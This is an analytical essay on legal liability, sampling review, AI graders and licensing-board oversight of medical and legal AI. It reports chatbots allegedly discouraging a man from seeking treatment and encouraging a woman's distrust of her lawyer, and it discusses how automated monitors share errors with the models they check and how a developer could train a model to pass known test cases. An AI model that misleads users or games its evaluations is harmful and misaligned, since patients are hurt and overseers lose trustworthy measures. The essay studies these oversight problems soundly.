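An AI system is neither an employee nor a legal person, so a patient can't sue it, but its owner can still be liable. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 Canadian case in which a tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements.

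Product liability makes a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product. Under strict product liability, the victim doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. American courts have not settled whether software counts as a product. In 2025 the judge in the Florida mother's suit against Character Technologies let product liability claims about the app's design go ahead, but the parties settled before trial.

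### One wrong recommendation

Suppose a hospital physician reviews a chatbot's draft replies to patients. The chatbot drafts a reply telling a man on warfarin that he can take ibuprofen for his knee. She approves it, and he has a serious bleed.

His negligence claim against the physician is strong. A competent doctor knows that the two drugs together raise the risk of bleeding, and his drug list was on her screen. She can't excuse herself by blaming the chatbot, because her job was to check its replies. If the hospital employs her, it has to pay as well. The hospital may itself have been negligent if it gave her 400 replies to check in an afternoon or ignored earlier complaints about the chatbot.

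A claim against the developer is harder. The patient would have to show that the chatbot was defective, not merely wrong once, and the developer holds most of the test results that could prove it. The developer would also argue that it sold the chatbot for use under a doctor's review. American drug makers have a similar defence, since they can usually meet their duty to warn patients by warning the doctor who prescribes the drug. It is unclear whether courts will extend that defence to AI.

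Now suppose the chatbot correctly warns against ibuprofen, but the physician deletes the warning because she wrongly believes the man has stopped taking warfarin. The man has no product claim because the chatbot worked. The legal test for the physician is still whether a competent doctor could have done the same. But the hospital's records show that she saw the correct warning and deleted it, and his lawyer will present them to the jury.

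Finally, suppose the physician reads only one reply in 20 and did not read this one. She can't have misjudged a reply she never saw, so the patient would have to argue that it was unreasonable to send advice about blood thinners without a check. If the hospital made that decision by setting the sampling rate, his claim is mainly against the hospital. The physician could still be negligent if earlier samples contained the same mistake and she did not report it.

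The developer would lose its best defence if it sold the chatbot for use without review, because it could no longer say that a doctor should have caught the error. *Explainability matters* (2025) similarly argues that manufacturers' liability would expand as machines make more judgements without human supervision. Utah's prescriber of record would be in a similar position to the sampling physician, except that her name is on every renewal.

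### What mock jurors decide

Most malpractice cases settle out of court, and few so far have involved AI, so researchers have tested invented cases on mock jurors. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes one such experiment, led by Brown radiology researcher Michael Bernstein and published in *NEJM AI* in 2025. More than 1,300 people judged two lawsuits, one over a missed brain bleed and one over a missed chest abnormality. The researchers randomly varied whether the radiologist had used AI, whether the AI had found the problem, and whether jurors learned the AI's error rate.

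In every version of the brain-bleed case, the radiologist missed the bleed. Just over 56% of participants sided with the patient when the story didn't mention AI, compared with 50% when the AI had also missed the bleed and nearly 75% when the AI had found it and the radiologist had disagreed. Information about the AI's errors made participants more forgiving of the radiologist. When they knew how often the AI's negative results were wrong, only a third sided with the patient in the version where both had missed the bleed.

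The same group then tested whether the radiologist's way of working matters, in an experiment with 282 participants. The AI always flagged the scan and the radiologist always found nothing. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* reports that 74.7% of jurors sided with the patient when the radiologist had read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. Only 52.9% did when the radiologist had read it first without the AI and then with it, which is close to the earlier figure for a radiologist with no AI. The jurors may have given credit for an independent opinion or simply for looking twice, and the experiment can't show which.

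Other experiments concern treatment. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) describes a 2020 experiment in which 2,000 American adults each read a story about a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or one five times as large, and the physician accepted or rejected the advice. The treatment harmed the patient in every version. Participants rated how reasonable the physician's decision was. Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 and added German adults and German physicians, whose views resemble those of the experts German courts appoint.

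| Physician's decision | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted advice to give the standard dose | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Rejected advice to give the standard dose | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Accepted advice to give the non-standard dose | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Rejected advice to give the non-standard dose | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

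*Average ratings from 1 (least reasonable) to 7 (most reasonable).*

All four groups judged physicians more harshly for rejecting standard advice than for accepting it. When the AI recommended the unusual dose, whether the physician accepted it made little difference to their judgments. Among Americans, the penalty for rejecting standard advice fell from 1.9 points in 2020 to 0.7 in 2023, perhaps because people had seen more of AI's mistakes by then, though the two samples may have differed in other ways.

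These ratings offer little reassurance to the physician who approved ibuprofen. Participants other than the German physicians gave the highest scores to physicians who had followed AI advice that matched ordinary practice, but the advice she followed contradicted it. All the participants also read a short story and answered alone, whereas real jurors hear experts from both sides and have to agree with one another.

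### Reasons to defer to AI, and to avoid it

A radiologist who knows these results has a reason to follow an AI she thinks is wrong. If she overrules a warning and is wrong, the warning is evidence against her. If she follows a false alarm, her patient has an unnecessary scan and some anxious days but is unlikely to sue. Grayson Baird, one of the radiology researchers, says in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you." Doctors who defer for this reason will raise the agreement rate without making anyone safer.

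The results also give her a reason to avoid AI. In the brain-bleed case, compared with using no AI, support for the patient was about six points lower if the AI also missed the bleed and almost 20 points higher if the AI found it. So if the AI flagged more than about a quarter of the bleeds she missed, she would on average face less sympathetic jurors than a colleague who worked without AI. But she would probably miss fewer bleeds with AI, and the experiment can't show which effect is larger. Tobia and colleagues warn that their study doesn't support keeping AI out of hospitals, because they assumed the hospital already used AI.

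Radiologists who read the scan before seeing the AI's result seem to face a smaller penalty for disagreeing with it, but this takes time. A hospital that bought the AI to save radiologists' time may not want to pay for a second reading.

### The moral crumple zone

A "moral crumple zone" is a person who takes the blame for a system she barely controls. The term comes from Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), which studied several high-profile accidents involving automated systems and the press coverage that followed. In a summary by EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers, a car's crumple zone protects the driver, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the expense of the nearest operator.

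One of Elish's cases is the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors over the Atlantic, the autopilot switched off, and the crew stalled the plane, killing all 228 people on board. The pilots made serious mistakes, but they had little practice flying by hand at that altitude because the automation normally flew the plane. A physician who approves hundreds of good replies and then misses a bad one is in a similar position.

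In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to divide the fault for harm involving generative AI between the victim, the company that deployed the system, the person who used it and the AI itself. About 36% gave the AI some of the blame. The researchers then explained that an AI can't bear legal fault and asked participants to divide it again. Where participants had blamed the AI, blame moved to the victim or the user in 27% to 73% of cases, depending on the measure. None of the scenarios involved a professional checking an AI's work for a patient, so the results are only weak evidence of how a jury would treat a doctor.

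Defenders of personal liability can answer that oversight means little if the overseer has nothing to lose. A hospital could pay a doctor to approve an AI's outputs all day, and without liability she would have little reason to read them. *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* quotes one psychiatrist who would hold a colleague responsible for trusting the machine if a patient then died by suicide: "It's still the psychiatrist's fault, you know." Liability also gives a professional a strong argument for refusing an unsafe workload.

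This argument assumes that responsibility makes people check better. *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* (Liu and Wu, 2026) tested this on 96 licensed physicians, who each diagnosed ten written cases, saw ChatGPT's advice and could then change their answers. Physicians who read that they bore full responsibility got 59.6% right, and a control group got 59.2%. Those who read that they shared responsibility equally with the AI's developers got 49.6%, though this drop could be chance. A third arrangement, "dynamic" responsibility, raised accuracy to 71.7%. Liu and Wu attribute this gain to reminders of responsibility when the physician and the AI disagreed.

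These results are imprecise because each group had only 24 physicians, and a statement on a screen is much less frightening than a lawsuit. The control group may also have assumed that they were fully responsible, as doctors usually do. Even so, the trial suggests that a hospital gains little by telling doctors they are fully responsible, and that a well-timed prompt may do more.

Whether to follow Elish's view or the case for liability should depend on how much control the overseer has. The physician who approved ibuprofen could see the drug list, knew the danger and could have stopped the reply. If she also had enough time, blaming her is fair, and the threat of a lawsuit may make her more careful. But the threat can't give her more time if she had ten seconds per reply, and it can't help a doctor who doesn't know the answer. In the CORA experiment, physicians often missed the same questions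 as the AI. A doctor whose name appears on a prescription she never saw has almost no control, and suing her mainly protects the people who designed the arrangement.

### The law at the end of 2026

The European Union is making it easier to sue developers. Its new Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, and holds manufacturers liable for harm from defective products regardless of fault. According to Inside Privacy, victims can also claim for psychological harm. Linklaters' *The Product Liability Directive* lists new rights to obtain evidence and new presumptions that a product was defective or caused the harm. These would help a patient who cannot examine the chatbot himself.

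All 27 member states must put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* notes that it applies only to products put on the market or into service after 8 December. Many countries were behind in September, when the Drug & Device Law Blog (2026) counted three that had finished and twelve with draft laws.

The directive leaves negligence claims against doctors and hospitals to national law, under which the patient generally still has to prove fault. The European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called in October for new liability rules, while the centre-right said the AI Act was enough. For now, a European patient may win more easily against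 the developer of an AI system than against the physician who approved the system's advice. The developer could still argue that its product is safe when a doctor checks it as intended, and no court has yet ruled on that argument under the new directive.

In the United States, the main private suits over AI medical advice involve no supervising professional. In July 2026 Scott Winters, a former pastor from Florida, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco. CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* reports that he alleges ChatGPT practised medicine without a licence by discouraging him from seeking treatment before he had a life-threatening blood clot in his lungs. OpenAI says that ChatGPT is not meant to replace medical professionals. According to Jezebel's *OpenAI Faces Its First Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Offering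 Near-Deadly Medical Advice*, Winters used an older model, GPT-4o, which allegedly told him to ignore friends who urged him to see a doctor.

At least two similar suits allege unlicensed advice. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes one in which parents say ChatGPT drew up a schedule for their daughter to come off the anti-seizure drug that was keeping her alive. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* reports that the other concerns a man who asked for help with his mental health.

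Unlike a licensing board, the plaintiffs suing OpenAI have to prove that ChatGPT's advice caused their injuries. Showing that ChatGPT has no licence may not be enough to prove negligence. In *Brown v. Shyne* (1926), New York's highest court held that a patient of an unlicensed practitioner still had to show that the treatment was careless, though the state's legislature later changed the rule. The OpenAI suits are in California, whose courts will have to decide how much the missing licence matters.

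The law is even less clear for supervised AI. In Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026), Michelle Mello, a Stanford law professor in Utah's advisory network, said courts had not settled whether Doctronic would bear the responsibility that normally falls on the doctor who signs a prescription. She said this was mainly because hardly anyone had brought them such a case.

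Insurers have to price this risk without court decisions to guide them. Doctronic says it has a first-of-its-kind malpractice policy for its AI. A doctor's own policy covers claims about her professional services, but it may be unclear whether those include a prescription renewal that an AI issued under her name. Sermo's *Who is responsible when AI makes a medical mistake?* relays advice that both clinicians and developers should check what their policies exclude. If a policy excludes AI errors, a doctor could have to pay damages herself for a system she doesn't control, and her patient could win a judgment that nobody can pay.

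### Matching liability to control

Liability would do more for safety if each party were liable for the decisions it controls. A developer controls the model, its testing and its updates, so it should pay for harm from defects whether or not a physician was supposed to catch them. The hospital decides which tool to buy, how many replies a physician must check and which replies go out unchecked, so it should be liable for those choices. The physician should be liable for replies she had a fair chance to read and correct, and for failing to report problems she noticed.

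Colorado adopted part of this approach in a 2026 law on automated decisions. Nguyen and colleagues explain that in certain discrimination suits, the law divides liability between developers and deployers according to their relative fault. The law doesn't cover malpractice, but a legislature could extend the principle to it.

Dividing damages by fault leaves a patient with less than the full award if one defendant can't pay. Suppose a jury awards $100,000 and finds the developer 80% at fault, the hospital 15% and the physician 5%. If each pays only its own share and the developer is bankrupt, the patient gets $20,000. Under joint and several liability, he can collect the full amount from any of them. Nguyen and colleagues suggest this rule for those who deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care. The rule protects the patient, but the physician's insurer could have to pay the developer's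 80%, which would make her a crumple zone again. Legislators could avoid this by applying the rule to the developer and the hospital but limiting the physician to her own share.

Courts would also need to know what the physician saw and how long she had. *Optimal Medical Liability for AI* (Chan, 2026) argues that the best liability rule depends on the record a system keeps, and that no single rule suits every case. Chan also points out that developers can design that record with future lawsuits in mind. For instance, a chatbot could make the physician tick a box confirming that she had checked the patient's drug list, then store the tick but not that the list took 20 seconds to load. A hospital should therefore settle what the system records before signing the contract, and give its physicians access to the logs.

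## How much AI activity can a profession supervise?

A doctor with ten seconds to check each AI reply can't do it properly, however much she stands to lose in court. The time she can spend on each one depends on how many replies need checking and how many people are qualified to check them.

Grow Therapy's coaching chatbot is a fairly small case. The company reported 352,649 conversations over ten months. If a clinician needed five minutes to read and judge each one, reviewing them all would take about 29,400 hours, which is full-time work for about 20 people over the same ten months.

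That is a lot of reading, but it is not impossible. According to Scult and colleagues, more than half of the company's roughly 25,000 clinicians have at least one client who uses the coach. If those clinicians shared the reading, each would spend about 14 minutes a month on it on average, and they would be reading about people they know. But the company would have to pay for that time, and it would still need reviewers who read across many clients.

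General-purpose chatbots are used on a much larger scale. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) reported that more than 300 million people a week asked ChatGPT about health in July. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available* gave a figure of 230 million for January. The *FSMB Census of Licensed Physicians in the United States, 2024* (2025) counted 1,082,187 physicians, or about one for every 277 of the July users. Reading one conversation per user each week, at five minutes per conversation, would take each physician about 23 hours a week.

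This compares users worldwide with doctors in one country. Even if only one user in five is American, the reading would take five million hours a week, which is full-time work for 125,000 doctors, or more than a tenth of the profession. A firmer American figure covers only messages about someone else's health care. EconoTimes' *OpenAI brings free ChatGPT workshops to caregivers in five US cities* reports that ChatGPT users in the US sent more than 40 million of these a week in October. That is about 37 a week for every US physician.

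The reviewers would also have to work outside normal working hours. In *State of the Prompt*, a Rutgers University project in which Americans shared a year of their ChatGPT conversations, the share of conversations about health was highest at around 5 and 6 am.

### What a clean sample can rule out

If professionals can't read everything, they can read a random sample. A sample measures common faults well but often misses rare ones.

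Suppose an AI system fails in a share *p* of cases. The chance that *n* randomly chosen cases contain no failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. If a doctor reviews 250 cases and finds no failures, she can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/250, or 1.2%. She can't rule out a rate of 1%, which would mean 100 failures in every 10,000 cases.

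| Cases reviewed, with no failures | Failure rates ruled out (95% confidence) | Chance that the sample would include a harm that occurs once in 10,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | Above 1.2% | 2.5% |
| 1,250 | Above 0.24% | 12% |
| 10,000 | Above 0.03% | 63% |
| 30,000 | Above 0.01% | 95% |

The first two rows match the early stages of Utah's prescribing pilots, in which doctors review 250 cases before the prescription goes out and another 1,000 after it goes out. If the AI seriously harms one patient in 10,000, there is an 88% chance that doctors will finish both stages without seeing such a case.

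Checking a sample of renewals afterwards doesn't help much with harms this rare. If doctors review 5%, each harmful renewal has a 5% chance of being in the sample. On average, 20 will have occurred by the time a reviewer sees one, and the reviewer also has to recognise that it is harmful.

Even a tiny failure rate in a widely used chatbot affects many people. If physicians checked 3,500 of ChatGPT's health replies and found nothing wrong, they couldn't rule out a fault that affects one user in 1,200. Among 300 million weekly users, such a fault would affect about 250,000 people a week.

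### A careless reviewer raises the agreement rate

Utah can reduce review of an AI system whose record is imperfect. In Legion Health's psychiatric drug pilot, for example, the system's rate of agreement with doctors must be above 98% in the first stage and above 99% in the second. A system that doctors would dispute 3% of the time has about a one-in-eight chance of passing the first stage, but almost no chance of passing the second. The two stages together are therefore a reasonable way to catch common disagreements.

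The bigger problem is that the filter measures the agreement rate, which depends on the reviewer as well as the AI. The table compares a careful reviewer, who disputes 65% of the AI's wrong decisions and 2% of its correct ones, with a hasty reviewer, who disputes 20% of the wrong decisions and 0.5% of the correct ones.

| Share of AI decisions that are wrong | Agreement rate with the careful reviewer | Agreement rate with the hasty reviewer |
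|---|---|---|
| 1% | 97.4% | 99.3% |
| 5% | 94.9% | 98.5% |
| 10% | 91.7% | 97.6% |

With a 98% threshold, the hasty reviewer would on average pass an AI that is wrong 5% of the time, and the careful reviewer would fail one that is wrong only 1% of the time. A company that wants to reach the next stage therefore has an incentive to prefer the hasty reviewer. The rate also weights every disagreement equally, so four disputes over paperwork count the same as four dangerous drug interactions.

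Checking whether decisions were correct requires evidence other than the reviewer's approval, such as an independent second opinion or later records of hospital admissions and stopped drugs. If the state checked those records for every patient in a pilot, it would be much more likely to find a harm that occurs once in 10,000 cases, but it would still need a comparison group to tell which admissions the AI caused.

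### Choosing which conversations to read

Clinicians can find more problems in the same number of hours if software chooses most of the cases they review. Grow Therapy reported that conversations flagged by its scoring were four times as likely to be poor as the others. Suppose the scoring flagged a tenth of all conversations, and that 8% of the flagged conversations and 2% of the rest were poor. A clinician can read 1,200 conversations in 100 hours. She would find about 96 poor ones if she read only flagged conversations, and about 31 if she chose at random.

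But if she reads only flagged conversations, she will never learn what the scoring misses, so she also needs to read a random sample of the unflagged ones. In this example, about 317,000 of Grow Therapy's conversations would be unflagged. If she read 300 of them and found nothing wrong, then by the rule of three, up to 1% of the unflagged conversations, or about 3,200, could still be poor.

Incident reports can reveal harms that the scoring and the sample both missed. A pharmacist might report a strange renewal, or a mother might report that her son has stopped sleeping and talks to a chatbot all night. But someone has to notice the harm and connect it with the AI. OpenAI says that AI judges reviewing millions of its conversations found some faults that users apparently couldn't perceive, and users are unlikely to report those.

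On a very large service, flagging can still leave professionals with many cases to review, even when the danger is rare. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of its weekly users, or 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, according to the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*. Spending five minutes on each person would take 2,500 full-time clinicians.

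Even that assumes a monitor that makes no mistakes. A monitor that caught 90% of these users and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else would flag about nine million people a week, and only 12% of the flags would be right. Reading them would take nearly 19,000 clinicians. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that can't keep up with the disturbing material it is supposed to review.

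### How well AI graders agree with clinicians

Language models therefore do most of this reading. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a network of more than 260 physicians who have reviewed over 700,000 example replies. Their comments become written criteria that researchers can use to assess far more replies than the physicians could read. Users exchange billions of health messages with ChatGPT every week, so the replies the physicians have reviewed equal less than 0.04% of one week's traffic. Automated monitors check that traffic for possible factual errors.

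Such a monitor is useful only if it judges replies roughly as a clinician would. Researchers often test this. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of studies that use language models as graders, counts 18 in mental and behavioural health alone. The results range from excellent to very poor.

AI graders do best on narrow questions. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) used GPT-5.1 graders to pick out the diagnoses in an AI's answer and decide whether the AI had merely repeated what a clinician told it. When an experienced clinician checked the results, at least 95% of what each grader picked out was right, and each grader found at least 96% of what it should have. Only one clinician did the checking, but the tasks left little room for disagreement.

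Judging whether an answer is safe or complete is harder. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which five open-source models graded answers to 270 medical questions on eight aspects of safety. The models agreed with human raters between 68% and 99% of the time. Raw agreement can overstate a grader's ability. If clinicians rate 95% of the answers safe, a grader that calls every answer safe will agree with them 95% of the time but miss every dangerous answer.

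AI graders have had some of their worst results in mental health. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses*, a 2026 paper on chatbot replies to people with psychosis, describes an earlier study in which AI graders agreed very little with human raters. The paper suggests that the study's ten-point scale and broad criteria partly explain the low agreement. It also cites a study of many medical tasks in which a panel of three models agreed with clinicians better than the clinicians agreed with one another.

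Psychologists who use a grader should therefore ask it questions with clear answers, such as "Did the reply accept that the neighbours are spying on him?", rather than "How supportive was the reply, from one to ten?" They should also check its answers against their own on a fresh sample after every change to the grader or the chatbot. Scult and colleagues say that Grow Therapy compares its scores with clinicians' ratings before it releases a new version, but they don't report how often the two agree.

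### Errors the grader shares

An AI grader can agree with clinicians most of the time and still miss serious errors. Language models learn from much of the same text, so the grader and the chatbot may both have learned the same outdated dose. The chatbot recommends the dose, the grader approves it, and no clinician reads the conversation because the grader didn't flag it. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* also cites evidence that models favour long answers and their own answers, which makes a model a poor choice to grade its own replies.

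Errors shared by a chatbot and its grader can also make progress look better than it is. OpenAI reports that the share of health replies with at least one flagged factual problem fell by 71% in two months. The improvement is probably real, since physicians who compared replies also preferred the new model to older ones. But the flagged rate includes only the errors the grader detects. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 wrong answers a day, and the grader makes the same mistake on 400 of them. The developer could fix the other 600 and bring the flagged rate to zero while the chatbot still gave 400 wrong answers a day.

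A grader from a different company may help, and so may a panel of several models, as long as they don't all make the same mistake. For drug doses and interactions, the grader could check each claim against a database that pharmacists maintain. Clinicians would still have to read some of the replies that every grader approved and look up any facts they are unsure of, because doctors and AI systems often get the same questions wrong.

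### Supervising the system

The number of outputs grows as more people use an AI system, but professionals can supervise the system itself as well as individual outputs. When Utah removed flecainide from Doctronic's approved list, that one decision covered every future request for the drug, whereas a reviewer checking renewals one at a time would have had to stop each one.

Supervising systems takes less reading, but it never ends because systems keep changing. OpenAI released one model to ChatGPT's free users in March 2026 and a better one in May, and by July it was offering paid users a third. In July it also began letting American users connect their medical records, which can change ChatGPT's advice even if the model stays the same.

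Licensing boards are poorly equipped to keep up with AI activity. An American medical board consists mostly of doctors who serve part-time, and few of its members or staff have ever tested software. To examine an AI system, a board would need engineers and statisticians as well as clinicians, and they would need access to the model and its records.

Suppose an examination takes two clinicians and two engineers six weeks. One such team could complete about eight a year. The 40 or so proposals before Utah's medical board would take the team five years. If each system changed significantly four times a year and needed a new examination each time, the team could keep up with only two.

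Nationally, a small increase in licence fees, which pay for most medical boards, could fund examinations of some AI systems. An extra $10 a year from each American physician would raise about $10.8 million, enough for 43 specialists at $250,000 each, including overheads. They could form ten teams and carry out 80 examinations a year, enough to cover 20 systems with four updates each. That might be enough for the main general-purpose chatbots, but not for all the specialised tools that hospitals buy.

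A state with 10,000 physicians would raise only $100,000 from the same fee, less than half the cost of one specialist. So the boards would have to pool their money and rely on a shared examination, much as they already rely on a national licensing exam for doctors.

The teams could save time by running a fixed set of test cases after each update and doing a full examination only if the results changed. Clinicians would write the cases once, including rare and dangerous ones that a random sample would almost never contain. The boards would have to keep the cases secret and run the tests themselves, because a developer that knew the cases could train its model to pass them.

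## Would professions protect the public, themselves or the AI companies?

If licensing boards paid a national team to test AI systems, the team would answer mostly to practising professionals, some of whom could lose work to those systems. If AI companies paid instead, the team would depend on the companies it was supposed to check. Either arrangement could lead to professional capture, in which oversight favours the interests of the profession or of the companies it oversees. A profession may keep out AI that would help people in order to protect its income, or let through AI that harms them because it relies on AI companies' money.

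### What licensing does to prices and quality

Without licensing, a bad doctor could undercut a good one and take patients who can't tell the difference until it is too late. A licence sets a minimum standard, but it also limits how many people can offer the service, which lets licence holders charge more. Some customers then go without, so the public can end up worse off even if every licence holder is excellent.

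The evidence that licensing raises prices is stronger than the evidence that it improves quality. Allensworth (2017), in *Foxes at the Henhouse*, describes licensing's effects on quality as dubious. In 2016 the economist Morris Kleiner and colleagues studied state rules that make nurse practitioners work under doctors' supervision, an arrangement close to professional oversight of AI. Stricter rules raised the price of a child's routine check-up by 3–16%, but the researchers found no effect on infant deaths or malpractice premiums.

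But licensing has sometimes saved lives. When American states began to license midwives in the early twentieth century, maternal deaths fell by roughly 7%, according to a 2020 paper by the economist Mark Anderson and colleagues. The midwife laws set a minimum standard for people who might have had no training, whereas the nursing rules put one trained group under another's supervision. Requiring a doctor to approve an AI's work could have either effect, depending on how safe the AI is without that approval.

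### The dentists who banned cheap tooth whitening

By about 2003, non-dentists were whitening teeth in North Carolina for less than dentists charged. Dentists complained to the state's dental board, mostly about low prices and seldom about harm to customers. Six of the board's eight members were practising dentists. The board sent at least 47 letters ordering whitening businesses and their suppliers to stop. Many of the letters warned that unlicensed dentistry was a crime, and the businesses stopped whitening teeth.

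The Federal Trade Commission took action against the board under antitrust law, which forbids competitors from joining together to shut out rivals. The board argued that it was exempt because it was a state agency. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against the board. It held that a board controlled by active members of a profession is exempt only if the state actively supervises it. The supervisor must examine the substance of the board's decisions, be able to veto or change them, and not compete in the same market.

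Boards can still act against AI after this ruling, but a board of doctors that ordered AI companies out of the state without going to court would take the same risk as the dentists. Pennsylvania's medical board chose a safer method when it sued Character Technologies, because a judge will decide what the company must do.

The ruling soon helped LegalZoom, a software company that sells legal documents online. It brought an antitrust suit against North Carolina's state bar in 2015 and settled within months. Under the settlement, LegalZoom could keep selling its documents there, but licensed lawyers had to review the templates. This was a sensible compromise, since a lawyer who corrects a template protects every customer who uses it.

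### Strict with outsiders, lenient with members

Rebecca Haw Allensworth, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, examined the membership rules of all 1,790 American licensing boards. She found that the law gives active members of the profession a majority on 85% of them. For a later book, *The Licensing Racket*, she attended board meetings and interviewed members and applicants. She concludes that boards protect insiders from competition, overlook unethical behaviour, and lack the resources to investigate even when they want to.

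Medical boards' disciplinary records support her. Only about 2% of complaints against American physicians lead to public discipline, though many complaints don't deserve it. Between 2016 and 2020, Tennessee's medical board revoked or suspended the doctor's licence in only a third of its sexual misconduct cases. In 2019 one of its members, on his second day in the job, described a doctor with two convictions for dealing in prescription drugs as "someone who has a good heart", and the board gave the doctor a licence again.

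A board with these habits would be badly suited to overseeing AI. It would probably be strict with a chatbot that works without a professional, because it is an outsider, but might be lenient with a doctor who approves 4,000 AI replies a day without reading them, because she is a colleague. If the law lets AI practise only under a professional's review, careless reviewers are the people a board most needs to discipline.

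### A chatbot and a closed lawsuit

Lawyers control their own regulation even more than other professions do, as Allensworth explains in Legal Talk Network's *The Licensing Racket Takes Aim at Professional Licensing in America* (2025). The insurer Nippon Life's March 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI raises the question of how far lawyers' monopoly extends to AI.

In January 2024 a woman settled a disability claim against Nippon on terms that barred her from bringing it again. She felt her lawyer had misled her and uploaded his letters to ChatGPT. The chatbot encouraged her distrust, according to Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross*. She fired the lawyer, tried to reopen the case and filed dozens of motions that courts found had no legitimate legal purpose. *OpenAI Sued for Unauthorized Practice of Law via ChatGPT* reports that Nippon is seeking $300,000 in compensation and $10 million in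 punitive damages from OpenAI. OpenAI said the complaint "lacks any merit whatsoever", according to Tuoi Tre News' *OpenAI hit with lawsuit claiming ChatGPT acted as an unlicensed lawyer*.

The suit relies on the usual argument for a licensed bar. According to PYMNTS, Nippon accepts that ChatGPT can pass a bar exam but points out that no state has admitted it to practise. Admission brings duties that an exam can't test. A competent lawyer would have told the woman that the settlement had ended her claim. A lawyer who filed dozens of pointless motions anyway could face court penalties and lose his licence, and his client could sue him for bad advice.

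The argument against banning chatbots from giving legal advice is that most people who need a lawyer can't pay for one. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States, found in 2022 that low-income Americans got no help or too little for 92% of their serious civil legal problems. A tenant facing eviction may have nowhere to turn but a chatbot. A ban could leave him worse off even if ChatGPT is often wrong, because he would have only his own guesses to rely on.

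Nippon's case is a poor test of either argument. The woman had a lawyer and dismissed him, so the legal system had not shut her out. Nippon was her opponent, not a bar defending its members or a client harmed by bad advice, and it is using a rule meant to protect clients to recover its costs. Lawyers would benefit from a broad ruling against OpenAI, but they didn't ask for one here.

A narrower remedy would deal with most of the harm. *Designed to Cross* argues that the line between legal information and legal practice should depend on what a system is built to do, not on its accuracy or disclaimers. OpenAI could, for example, train ChatGPT to recognise a final settlement, explain what it means and decline to draft motions that ignore it. That would spare the courts those motions and still let a tenant ask what to bring to a hearing.

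### Telling a safety objection from a protective one

A profession that objects to AI on safety grounds should be able to name the harm and explain how it would happen. Members of Utah's medical board did so when they raised the drug flecainide, though in its letter the board was also concerned with who gets the work. An objection deserves more trust when patients or pharmacists report injuries than when competitors complain about low prices, as North Carolina's dentists did.

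A profession should judge its own members by the same test it applies to AI systems. For example, a bar association that wants to ban a chatbot because 5% of its answers are wrong should first find out how often lawyers are wrong about similar questions, and what happens to people who get no answer.

The remedy a profession asks for is often the best clue to whose interests it is protecting. If the danger is a missed drug interaction, an automatic check against a list of interactions may be enough, and a profession that wants a doctor to approve every AI reply needs to give a further reason. It should also say what evidence would change its position. A profession that would insist on paid review even after a fair trial had shown that the review made care worse is probably protecting its income.

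A self-interested objection can still be correct. Whitening chemicals can burn gums, whatever the dentists' motives were.

### Reviewers and advisers whom AI companies pay

AI companies influence their overseers most directly by employing them. The clinicians who review Grow Therapy's chatbot, the manufacturer's safety officer in England and the doctors who checked Doctronic's renewals all have ties to the company whose product they judge. Their licences are the main safeguard, but some evidence suggests that licences aren't enough. Yoo and colleagues cite interviews with staff who review AI products for fairness and accountability, which found that the reviewers' influence depended on their company's support.

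That shows employed reviewers can be weak, but not that they are biased. Doctronic's doctors didn't approve everything, but nobody knows whether independent doctors would have disagreed more often. Utah could find out by giving both groups the same cases without telling them what the AI or the other group had decided.

Advisory councils are less closely tied to the company. In October 2025 OpenAI set up an eight-member council of experts on well-being and AI, mainly researchers and clinicians in psychology, psychiatry and child development. OpenAI said it would remain responsible for its own decisions, so the council can't veto a product. The announcement didn't say whether OpenAI would pay the members, or how much. Outsiders can't easily judge the council's influence unless the company publishes the advice it rejects.

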